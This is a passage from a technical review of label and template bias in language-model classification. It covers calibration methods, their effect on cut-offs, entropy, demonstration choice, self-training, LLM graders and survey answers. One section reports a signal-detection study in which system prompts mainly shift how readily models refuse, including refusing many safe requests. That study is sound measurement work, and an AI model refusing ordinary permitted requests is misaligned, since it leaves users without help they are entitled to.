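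Prior matching, the method of Liusie and colleagues, centres the probabilities instead of the log-odds. It searches for the label weights α_k, described earlier, that satisfy this equation for every class:

(1/N) × Σ [α_k P(y_k | text j) / Σ_i α_i P(y_i | text j)] = P(y_k)

For two labels, the search comes down to finding one number to subtract from the log-odds.

The two methods can disagree when one score is extreme. For example, suppose four reviews have log-odds of 1, 2, 3 and 14. Their average is 5, so batch calibration labels only the last one Positive. Prior matching subtracts about 2.8, which brings the average probability to 0.50 and makes the last two Positive. The extreme review raises the average log-odds a lot, but its probability can't exceed one, so it affects prior matching much less.

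Liusie and colleagues tested FlanT5 large without demonstrations, averaging over six templates and many choices of label words. The last column uses the correct labels to find the best possible weights, so it is a ceiling for methods of this kind:

| Task | Uncorrected | Empty input | Prior matching | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, inference between sentences | 45.2% | 75.2% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
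| MNLI, inference between sentences | 43.5% | 66.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |
| IMDB film reviews | 85.4% | 92.1% | 93.1% | 93.5% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 78.8% | 89.1% | 90.9% | 91.2% |

On SNLI, the model often gave high probabilities to the words for entailment and contradiction, so it chose neutral too rarely. Correcting this added more than 30 points, and correcting with the empty input, which needs no texts, produced most of that gain.

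Prior matching came within about a point of the ceiling on all four tasks. It reduced the standard deviation across templates and label words from 14.0 points to 1.6 on Rotten Tomatoes, but only from 13.7 to 9.3 on SNLI, where the choice of wording still mattered. These are the best zero-shot results for any of the corrections, but FlanT5's training had covered similar tasks, and a correction can recover more accuracy when the model has already learned the task.

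### A small labelled sample

RBCorr, from Bhatt and Ivanova, applies the batch calibration formula to a sample with equal numbers of texts from each class. It uses the labels only to balance the sample.

Balancing the sample removes the main weakness of an unlabelled batch. The unbiased model from the earlier example has average log-odds of zero on a balanced sample, so RBCorr does not change its labels, even on a site where 80% of reviews are favourable.

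Bhatt and Ivanova tried samples of 20 to 1,000 questions and drew each size 100 times. Accuracy rose only slightly beyond 100 questions. With Llama 3.1 8B and two demonstrations in the prompt, the corrections compared as follows:

| Questions | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, yes or no | 59.0% | 70.8% | 85.5% | 87.9% |
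| Arithmetic, yes or no | 74.2% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 86.6% |
| SNLI, three labels | 49.0% | 60.7% | 53.3% | 54.4% |
| Humanities exam, four options | 52.5% | 42.5% | 52.1% | 51.8% |

RBCorr and batch calibration performed similarly, as expected on test sets with classes of equal size. RBCorr should do better when class sizes differ. On SNLI, contextual calibration, which uses content-free strings, beat both by more than six points, so such strings are not always the weakest choice. The instruction-tuned version gained at most 5.8 points from RBCorr on any dataset, partly because it started with less bias.

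Someone who has labelled examples can also use them to choose how much of the reference value to subtract. Zhou and colleagues multiply the batch average by a strength between −5 and 5, where 0 means no correction and 1 means ordinary batch calibration, and keep the strength that gives the best accuracy on the labelled examples. With one demonstration per class and 128 labelled examples per class, this raised average accuracy only from 74.3% to 75.3%.

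### When the class shares change

A reference value from real texts goes out of date when the mix of texts changes, even if the template's bias stays the same. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested a way of following such changes without labels. They average a model's label probabilities over an earlier set of texts and call the result its implicit prior. For new texts, the correction is

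corrected log-odds = log-odds − log-odds of the implicit prior + log-odds of the estimated new shares

An algorithm called expectation–maximisation estimates the last term. It starts from a guess at the new shares, uses that guess to correct every text's probabilities, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing.

If the implicit prior is 0.70 for Positive and the new estimate is 0.50, the cinema review's log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.54, a probability of 0.63. If the mix of texts has not changed, the last two terms should cancel, leaving the probabilities unchanged. The method therefore adjusts for changes in the class shares but does not remove the template's original bias.

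Iqbal and colleagues simulated changes in class shares by resampling labelled test sets, and applied the method to Jev, the commercial decision service. Jev's expected calibration error fell by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two datasets where it had been largest. They found no significant effect on the other three datasets. Recalibrating on labelled data reduced the error much further.

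Those two datasets also had the clearest label bias. In the zero-shot models Iqbal and colleagues tested, the distance between the implicit priors and the true class shares was 0.17 to 0.38 on financial news, 0.23 to 0.27 on hate speech, and at most 0.033 on a set of customer requests. Label bias thus remains large in some recent zero-shot systems, and its size depends heavily on the task.

### Moving a correction to another prompt

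In Bhatt and Ivanova's transfer test, a bias correction measured in one prompt format rarely worked in another, so reusing a correction to save work after rewriting a prompt is unreliable. They computed RBCorr's averages from 500 questions in one format, subtracted them from the scores in another, and compared the result with a correction measured in the second format.

The borrowed correction kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy in only 65 of 624 cases.

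This criterion is hard to apply where there was little to gain, because 80 per cent of a very small change is mostly noise. Nearly half of the 624 cases are exam questions, and on those RBCorr changed the accuracy of the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models by at most 0.7 points, even in the format where it was measured.

Averaged over all 624 cases, corrections borrowed from another format barely changed accuracy (by −0.02 percentage points) and made the answers slightly more lopsided than no correction at all. In individual cases, a correction that worked when moved from one format to another often did not work in the opposite direction.

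A user who rewrites a template should therefore measure the reference value again. If the method uses content-free strings, this takes a few runs of the model. With RBCorr, the user has to score the labelled texts again but can reuse their labels.

### Changing the model instead of its output

All these corrections leave the model as it is and adjust what comes out. He, Long and Roy (2024), in *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*, change the model itself. A layer in a neural network typically multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds a list of fixed offsets:

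output = W × input + b

He et al. adjust only the offsets b, which are called "bias parameters" (the term is unrelated to label bias). They make up about 0.1% of the parameters in RoBERTa-large, the model used in most of the experiments.

They first had GPT-4 write 1,000 null inputs, from symbols to sentences such as "A message without purpose." A second model scored how naturally the answer phrase, for example "It is about ___.", follows each of them, and the best 800 stayed in. The training step then pushes the label probabilities on these inputs toward an equal split. For K labels, it measures the distance from that split as

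D(P) = Σ (1/K) × log[(1/K) / P(y)]

D is 0.51 for probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, and zero for an equal split. The quantity to minimise is the average D over a batch of null inputs plus the D of the batch's average probabilities.

Training has to stop early, or the model could learn to give every label the same probability regardless of the text. He et al. stop after one batch of 32 null inputs because accuracy became unstable and fell when they continued.

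Without demonstrations, the original model's average score over eight datasets was 44.3. Dividing its output by the probabilities from a short neutral text raised the average to 51.1, and adjusting the offsets instead raised it to 54.0. Two datasets account for about two thirds of the 2.9-point gap between the corrections. On Twitter sentiment, the original model scored 19.7, output correction 43.4 and adjusted offsets 51.7. On encyclopedia topics, the scores were 58.2, 54.1 and 61.8, in the same order. The two corrections tied on news topics, and output correction scored 1.3 points higher on separating subjective from objective sentences.

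The reported scores are probably a little too high. He and colleagues tracked accuracy on the full test sets after each batch, at several learning rates, to find a good stopping point. They therefore based the rule of stopping after one batch partly on test labels, which a real zero-shot user doesn't have.

An adjustment made for one task lowered performance on the others by no more than 2%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Adjusting all the model's parameters instead of only the offsets gave a lower average, 51.9.

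The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which rules out commercial models available only through an interface. It also requires a separate set of offsets for each task and its label words. He et al. tried the method on Llama-2 7B too, but most of their evidence comes from a model with 355 million parameters. Current models are hundreds of times larger, so it is unclear how useful the method is for them.

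## How template bias distorts later uses of label probabilities

Label probabilities are usually used for a further task, such as sorting reviews, publishing those above a cut-off, reporting what share is favourable, or choosing doubtful ones for a person to read. Template bias distorts some of these uses but not others. A short derivation shows which uses are distorted by the simplest kind of bias, which adds the same amount to the log-odds of every text. Real biases are less regular, as the Twitter posts and computer logs showed, so the results below are the best case.

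### What a constant shift preserves

Let s(x) be the log-odds of Positive that an unbiased template would give text x, and let b be the bias. The biased template gives

s′(x) = s(x) + b

Subtracting one text's log-odds from another's removes b:

s′(x₁) − s′(x₂) = s(x₁) − s(x₂)

The review that ranked higher without the bias therefore still ranks higher with it. Probability rises with log-odds, so sorting by probability gives the same order. Someone who only wants the ten most favourable reviews can ignore the bias.

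The bias does not cancel when a text's score is compared with a fixed number instead of another text's score. The table below shows five reviews with a template bias of 2.20. Review C is the cinema review, assuming its template's bias is in fact 2.20, and the other four are invented.

| Review | Unbiased log-odds | Unbiased probability | Biased log-odds | Biased probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
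| A | 3.00 | 0.95 | 5.20 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.62 | 2.70 | 0.94 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| D | −2.00 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| E | −4.00 | 0.02 | −1.80 | 0.14 |

With the 50% cut-off, the biased template labels four reviews Positive instead of two. Counting labels now gives an estimated 80% share of favourable reviews, up from 40%, and averaging the probabilities gives 68%, also up from 40%. Review D now looks the most doubtful, when it should be B.

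A cinema that prints only reviews above 0.90 would now print B as well as A, because with this bias a cut-off of 0.90 is equivalent to an unbiased cut-off of 0.50. A site that sends every review to a person unless one label reaches 0.90 would do worse. The site intends to check reviews with unbiased probabilities between 0.10 and 0.90, but it would instead check those between 0.01 and 0.50 and publish everything above 0.50 without a person reading it.

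Even the ranking becomes unreliable if the scores come from two templates. If D were scored with the biased template and C with an unbiased one, D would have log-odds of 0.20 and C −0.81, so D would rank higher despite being the less favourable review.

The sentiment prompt of Zhao and colleagues is a real example of a prompt that ranks reviews well but needs a cut-off other than 0.50. A cut-off of 0.68, which is 0.75 in log-odds, gave 94% accuracy. If the bias is 0.75 on every review, every other cut-off must also be raised by 0.75 in log-odds. A user who wants reviews with an unbiased probability of at least 0.90 would then need a cut-off of 0.95. Adding 0.18, the difference between 0.50 and 0.68, would give an impossible probability of 1.08.

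### Response bias and the ability to discriminate

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, has separate measures for how well a judge tells two kinds of thing apart and how readily the judge gives one of the answers. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied it to models that must refuse unsafe requests and answer safe ones. Let H be the share of unsafe requests the model refuses and FA the share of safe requests it refuses. Then

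discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

response criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A lower criterion means the model refuses more readily.

If the scores for safe and unsafe requests follow bell curves of equal width, a constant shift toward refusal adds the same amount to z(H) and z(FA), which lowers c but leaves d′ unchanged. For example, a model that refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. A shift of one standard deviation toward refusal raises the refusal rate for unsafe requests to 98%, which looks like progress, but d′ is still 2 because the rate for safe requests also rises, to 50%.

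Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. Each prompt had one of eight priorities, such as answering directly or refusing harm, at one of three levels of clarity. The priority explained much more of the variation in the criterion than in discriminability (partial eta squared of 0.286 against 0.080). All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusal than when it stressed answering.

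Clearer prompts lowered the average criterion from 0.506 to 0.363, while d′ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. At those averages, a model would refuse roughly 75% of unsafe requests and 5% of safe ones with vague prompts, and 80% and 6% with the clearest prompts.

This is only an analogy for classification templates, because Gupta and Tanwisuth studied written replies, not label probabilities. The samples for three of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were also small, at 28 to 30 requests each. The assumption of equal widths is doubtful too. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found unequal widths in all three models tested on factual questions. When widths are unequal, moving the criterion alone can change d′, so some of the small effect on discriminability may come from a shift in the criterion rather than a change in discrimination.

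Cacioli also points out that a high expected calibration error can come either from a model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones or from one that can but is always too confident.

A constant bias cannot make a model rank texts worse than chance. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, uses this to rule out such a bias as the explanation for some below-chance rankings. Four commercial models judged whether people or AI had written short German chat messages, and each called at most 16% of the AI messages AI. Their confidence ratings, however, differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked an AI message above a human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, while GPT-5.4-mini did so 20% to 34% of the time.

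Claude Opus 4.6 could evidently tell many of the messages apart, and a lower cut-off for "AI" would have caught more of the AI messages. Changing the cut-off would not fix GPT-5.4-mini's ratings, because they rank the messages in nearly the reverse of the correct order.

### Three or more labels

With three labels, the ranking is no longer safe. The probability of Positive depends on how much goes to the other two labels together, and a bias toward one of them affects some texts more than others. Suppose a template makes Neutral four times as probable relative to the other labels:

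| Review | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, unbiased | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| G, unbiased | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| F, biased | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| G, biased | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

Review F has a higher Positive probability than G before the bias and a much lower one after it, because the bias multiplies the Neutral probability, which was higher for F. The log-odds between any two labels still shift by the same constant for every review, so ranking by the log-odds of Positive against Negative would keep F ahead.

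Template bias matters when models grade texts on a scale. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) tested five open models that scored a text or a pair of texts without demonstrations. Each score was the average of the permitted numbers, weighted by the model's probabilities. To find out which numbers a model prefers, Asato and colleagues asked it for a random integer in the same range and measured how far its probabilities were from equal.

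Correcting for this preference changed the order of the texts, sometimes greatly. Before correction, Llama-3.1-8B's similarity scores for pairs of sentences had a rank correlation of 7.45 with human scores, where 100 is a perfect match. Contextual calibration raised it to 31.5, and the random-number method, with the task's instructions included, raised it to 47.0. With only two labels, neither correction could have changed this correlation.

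Llama was the extreme case, whereas Mistral-7B barely changed, going from 79.6 to 79.4 with contextual calibration and to 79.8 with the random numbers. Some corrections made the order worse. For example, Llama's correlation on summaries fell from 13.6 to 12.2 with contextual calibration. Asato and colleagues used labelled texts to choose how strongly to apply their own correction, so part of its advantage may come from those labels.

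### Entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ p(y) × log₂ p(y)

With two labels, entropy is 1 bit when each has a probability of 0.50, and it falls to zero as the probability of one label approaches 1. Researchers use entropy to find texts that a model classifies with high or low confidence.

For the cinema review and the empty slot of its template, the values are:

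| Input | Uncorrected probability of Positive | Entropy | Corrected probability of Positive | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty slot | 0.90 | 0.47 bits | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| Cinema review | 0.80 | 0.72 bits | 0.31 | 0.89 bits |

Before the correction, the model appears more confident about an empty input than about an actual review. Entropy depends on how far the log-odds are from zero in either direction, and the bias shifts every text's log-odds by the same amount. Even with two labels, the bias can therefore change how texts rank by entropy, although it can't change how they rank by the probability of either label.

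### Choosing a demonstration by its entropy

Template bias got its name from an experiment that ran into this problem. Liu and Wang wanted to find a good demonstration without labelling a whole dataset. They looked for the text with the highest information gain, which is how much reading the text x reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

information gain = H(Y) − H(Y | x)

The first term is the same for every candidate in a task, so the text with the lowest entropy has the highest gain. Uncorrected probabilities can badly distort the gain. If the first term comes from the empty slot, the cinema review has a gain of 0.47 − 0.72 = −0.25 bits, as though reading it made the label less certain. With corrected probabilities, the gain is 0.11 bits.

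The experiment had four steps:

1. Draw 100 unlabelled texts from the training set.
2. Run each through the zero-shot template and compute the entropy of its label probabilities.
3. Choose the text with the lowest entropy and give it its correct label.
4. Use it as the only demonstration in the prompt and measure accuracy on 300 test texts.

A second version divided the probabilities in step 2 by those from content-free strings before computing the entropy. Liu and Wang compared both with choosing at random and with the opposite rule, choosing the text with the highest entropy. They repeated everything with five random seeds for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and two for GPT-3. Average accuracy over six tasks was:

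| How the demonstration was chosen | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 43.3% | 46.8% | 63.4% |
| Highest entropy, uncorrected | 41.5% | 48.2% | 66.6% |
| Lowest entropy, uncorrected | 46.2% | 47.8% | 68.3% |
| Lowest entropy, corrected | 48.8% | 55.9% | 70.3% |

Correcting template bias first helped all three models on average. For GPT-J and GPT-3, it raised accuracy or left it unchanged on every task. GPT-J gained the most, rising from 64.1% to 83.7% on encyclopedia topics and from 34.3% to 47.8% on question types.

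GPT-2 XL's gain comes entirely from film reviews, where accuracy rose from 52.8% to 85.8%. Its average on the other five tasks fell from 44.9% to 41.4%. The largest drop was on news topics, from 44.5% to 32.9%, but results there varied by more than 12 points between seeds, so with only five runs, the drop could be due to chance. The gain on film reviews is much too large and consistent to be due to chance.

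Liu and Wang then applied the correction to the opposite rule, on film reviews and encyclopedia topics. Accuracy fell in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, for example from 72.2% to 53.1% for GPT-2 XL on film reviews and from 70.9% to 54.9% for GPT-J on encyclopedia topics. The exception was GPT-2 XL on encyclopedia topics, where accuracy rose from 30.7% to 32.0%.

They argue that the uncorrected rule had been picking informative texts by accident. With a bias of 2.20 toward Positive, a review with log-odds of zero appears neutral, but its unbiased log-odds are −2.20, which makes it fairly clearly unfavourable. After the correction, the highest-entropy texts are those that resemble an empty slot, and they make poor demonstrations.

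That explanation fits the numbers, but the label of the chosen text could also explain them. When a template is biased toward Positive, the text with the lowest uncorrected entropy will usually be a strongly positive review. Models often repeat the label of a single demonstration, so a Positive one would strengthen the bias. GPT-2 XL's score of 52.8%, which hardly varies between seeds, is about what a model gets by giving nearly every review the same label. The corrected rule can also choose a strongly negative review, whose label would counteract the bias. If so, the demonstration helps because of its label, regardless of what information the text contains.

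A further test by Liu and Wang helps to separate these explanations. They also applied contextual calibration to the finished one-demonstration prompt, which should remove much of any bias that the demonstration's label adds or offsets. On film reviews, GPT-2 XL then scored 74.5% with the selected demonstration and 76.7% with a random one, so selection no longer helped. GPT-J still scored higher with the selected demonstration, at 94.5% compared with 88.6%.

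In the other experiment, GPT-2 XL received four film-review demonstrations in each of the 16 possible arrangements of Positive and Negative labels. With the labels and their order held fixed, the corrected rule still beat all the alternatives in 13 of the 16. So the label probably explains much of the 33-point jump with one demonstration, but the choice of text also matters.

In their last check, Liu and Wang replaced the correct label with a random one. GPT-J's accuracy on encyclopedia topics fell from 83.7% to 36.3% with the selected demonstration, and from 61.8% to 50.3% with a randomly chosen one. They take this as a sign that informative texts depend more on having the right label, but the result would be the same if the selected demonstration were a clear example that the model copies closely.

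The correction is also imprecise. When Liu and Wang tried the top-ranked texts one at a time, the third did better than the second, and they suspect that the content-free strings gave an inaccurate estimate of the bias.

### Training on the model's own labels

A model can also label texts for its own further training, in which case it learns any bias in the labels. Zhao, Wan and colleagues (2024) studied this with RoBERTa-large in *Correcting Language Model Bias for Text Classification in True Zero-Shot Learning*.

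The model first sorted 7,600 news articles using four label words and the template "A ___ news:" followed by the article. "Business" had an average probability of 0.46 and "politics" 0.06, although the classes were equal in size. Of the 1,900 politics articles, the model labelled 1,217 as business and 356 correctly. With the template "This topic is about ___" after the article, it labelled 1,214 politics articles correctly but mislabelled 786 business articles as technology. Overall accuracy was 67% with the first template and 74% with the second.

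For training, they took 200 unlabelled texts per class, had the model label them, and kept the five most confident texts for each label. In the corrected version, they divided each label's probability by its average over the unlabelled texts before choosing. These are the accuracies after training, for a version of the method without its other refinements:

| Task | Number of labels | Before training | Trained on uncorrected labels | Trained on corrected labels |
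|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia topics | 14 | 68.0% | 69.7% | 86.3% |
| Yahoo question topics | 10 | 47.5% | 42.8% | 57.2% |
| News topics | 4 | 75.9% | 72.6% | 79.4% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2 | 68.3% | 80.7% | 85.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 2 | 75.5% | 87.9% | 90.9% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 2 | 84.3% | 86.8% | 88.0% |

On two of the tasks with more than two labels, the model performed worse after training on uncorrected labels than with no training. Some low-probability labels received no training examples.

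The correction added 7 to 17 points on the three topic tasks but only 1 to 4 on the reviews. The derivation for two labels predicts such a gap. A constant bias doesn't change which five reviews are the most Positive and which five are the most Negative, provided at least five get each label. The model therefore trains on much the same reviews with or without the correction.

### Fault reports and graders

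A bias toward one label distorts any count of labels, and pooling different sources can hide it. In the zero-shot test by Patel and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled 51.8% of the 600 log excerpts as anomalous, close to the true rate of 50%, but the figure ranged from 11.3% to 92.0% across the four kinds of log.

Some common measures of quality reward such a lean. Mistral-Small-22B reported an anomaly in 98.7% to 100% of cases on three of the four kinds of log. Its accuracy there was 50.0% to 50.7%, no better than tossing a coin, but its F1 scores were at least 0.67. The F1 score combines precision, the share of reported anomalies that are real, with recall, the share of real anomalies that the model reports:

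F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When half the cases are anomalies, a program that always answers "anomaly" has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. Averaged over all prompts, Mistral-Small had an F1 of 0.644 and Qwen2.5-14B had 0.560. Anyone choosing by F1 would therefore pick Mistral-Small, whose score is higher partly because it answers "anomaly" more often. As with the other log results, the template may not account for all of this bias.

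The same difficulty arises when a language model grades another system's answers as correct or incorrect, and the share it accepts becomes the system's reported accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between the two. Let θ be the true accuracy, q₁ the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and q₀ the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. Then

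expected share accepted = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Their example is a lenient grader with q₁ = 0.90 and q₀ = 0.70. It overstates a system's accuracy when the truth is below 0.75 and understates it above. A grader with the same discriminability and no lean would have about 0.82 for both values:

| True accuracy | Share accepted by the lenient grader | Share accepted by the grader with no lean |
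|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Removing the lean helps when the system is mediocre and hurts when it is good, because the grader's remaining mistakes no longer offset one another. A correction for template bias is therefore not enough to make a reported share accurate. Lee and colleagues instead solve the equation for θ:

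θ = (share accepted + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the lenient grader's 0.84, this gives (0.84 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.90. The user needs human-graded answers to estimate q₀ and q₁. In one case, about 200 answers were enough for a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points.

The expected share rises with θ, so a leaderboard graded with one prompt keeps its order if the grader is equally good at judging every system. Scores from different grading prompts may not be comparable. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama-3.1-8B grade the same 200 answers to questions about videos, changing only the four worked examples in its instructions. People accepted 56.5% of the answers. The model accepted 58% when one of the four examples was an acceptance, about 55% when two were, and 86% when three were.

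At 86%, it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7, and it agreed with people no better than before. This bias toward accepting answers comes from the demonstrations, not the template, but the bias would add about 30 points to a published score even if the answers did not change.

Ahmad and colleagues think that examples of rejection had no comparable effect because the grader is already biased toward Yes, and these examples must first cancel that bias. Their results fit this explanation poorly, since with balanced examples the grader accepted slightly fewer answers than people did. They did not record the log-odds of Yes and No, which would have tested the explanation directly. The set with three acceptances also contained a different mix of question types, though the differences in accuracy between types look too small to explain a 30-point jump.

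### Survey answers

Researchers also give language models opinion surveys and compare the label probabilities with the answers of real populations. These questions have no correct answers that could expose a bias. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from a US census survey, without demonstrations, and rescaled the probabilities of the answer letters.

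At first, the answers of larger models had higher entropy, but the entropy hardly depended on the question, so it was not good evidence of a wider range of opinion. It was about the same for a question about a person's sex as for one about whether the person had given birth in the past year, although the US population splits almost evenly on the first and mostly answers No to the second.

This was largely because every model was biased toward the letter A, small models most strongly. Reversing the two answers to the question about sex could change GPT-2's apparent population from mostly one sex to mostly the other. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged the probabilities over the possible answer orders, the link between size and entropy disappeared, and models without instruction tuning split probability almost equally among the answers to every question. Even for GPT-4, the model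 closest to the census, the probabilities were closer to the census than to an equal split on only six of the 25 questions.

These near-equal splits also explain some earlier claims about whose opinions models share. A model that spreads its answers evenly will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided. In one set of opinion polls, the groups that earlier work had found closest to the models, such as moderates and people with lower incomes, were also the most evenly divided.

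However, averaging probabilities over the two answer orders can understate a model's confidence. Suppose a model's unbiased log-odds for one of two answers are 1, a probability of 0.73, and its bias toward the label A adds 4 to the log-odds of whichever answer is listed first. The answer's log-odds are then 5 when it is first and −3 when it is second, which correspond to probabilities of 0.99 and 0.05. The average probability is 0.52, which suggests the model has almost no preference, while the average of the log-odds is 1, the correct value.

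The averaging may therefore have masked preferences in some of the smaller models. Larger models, which had a weaker preference for A, also came out near an equal split, so this masking probably does not explain the whole result.
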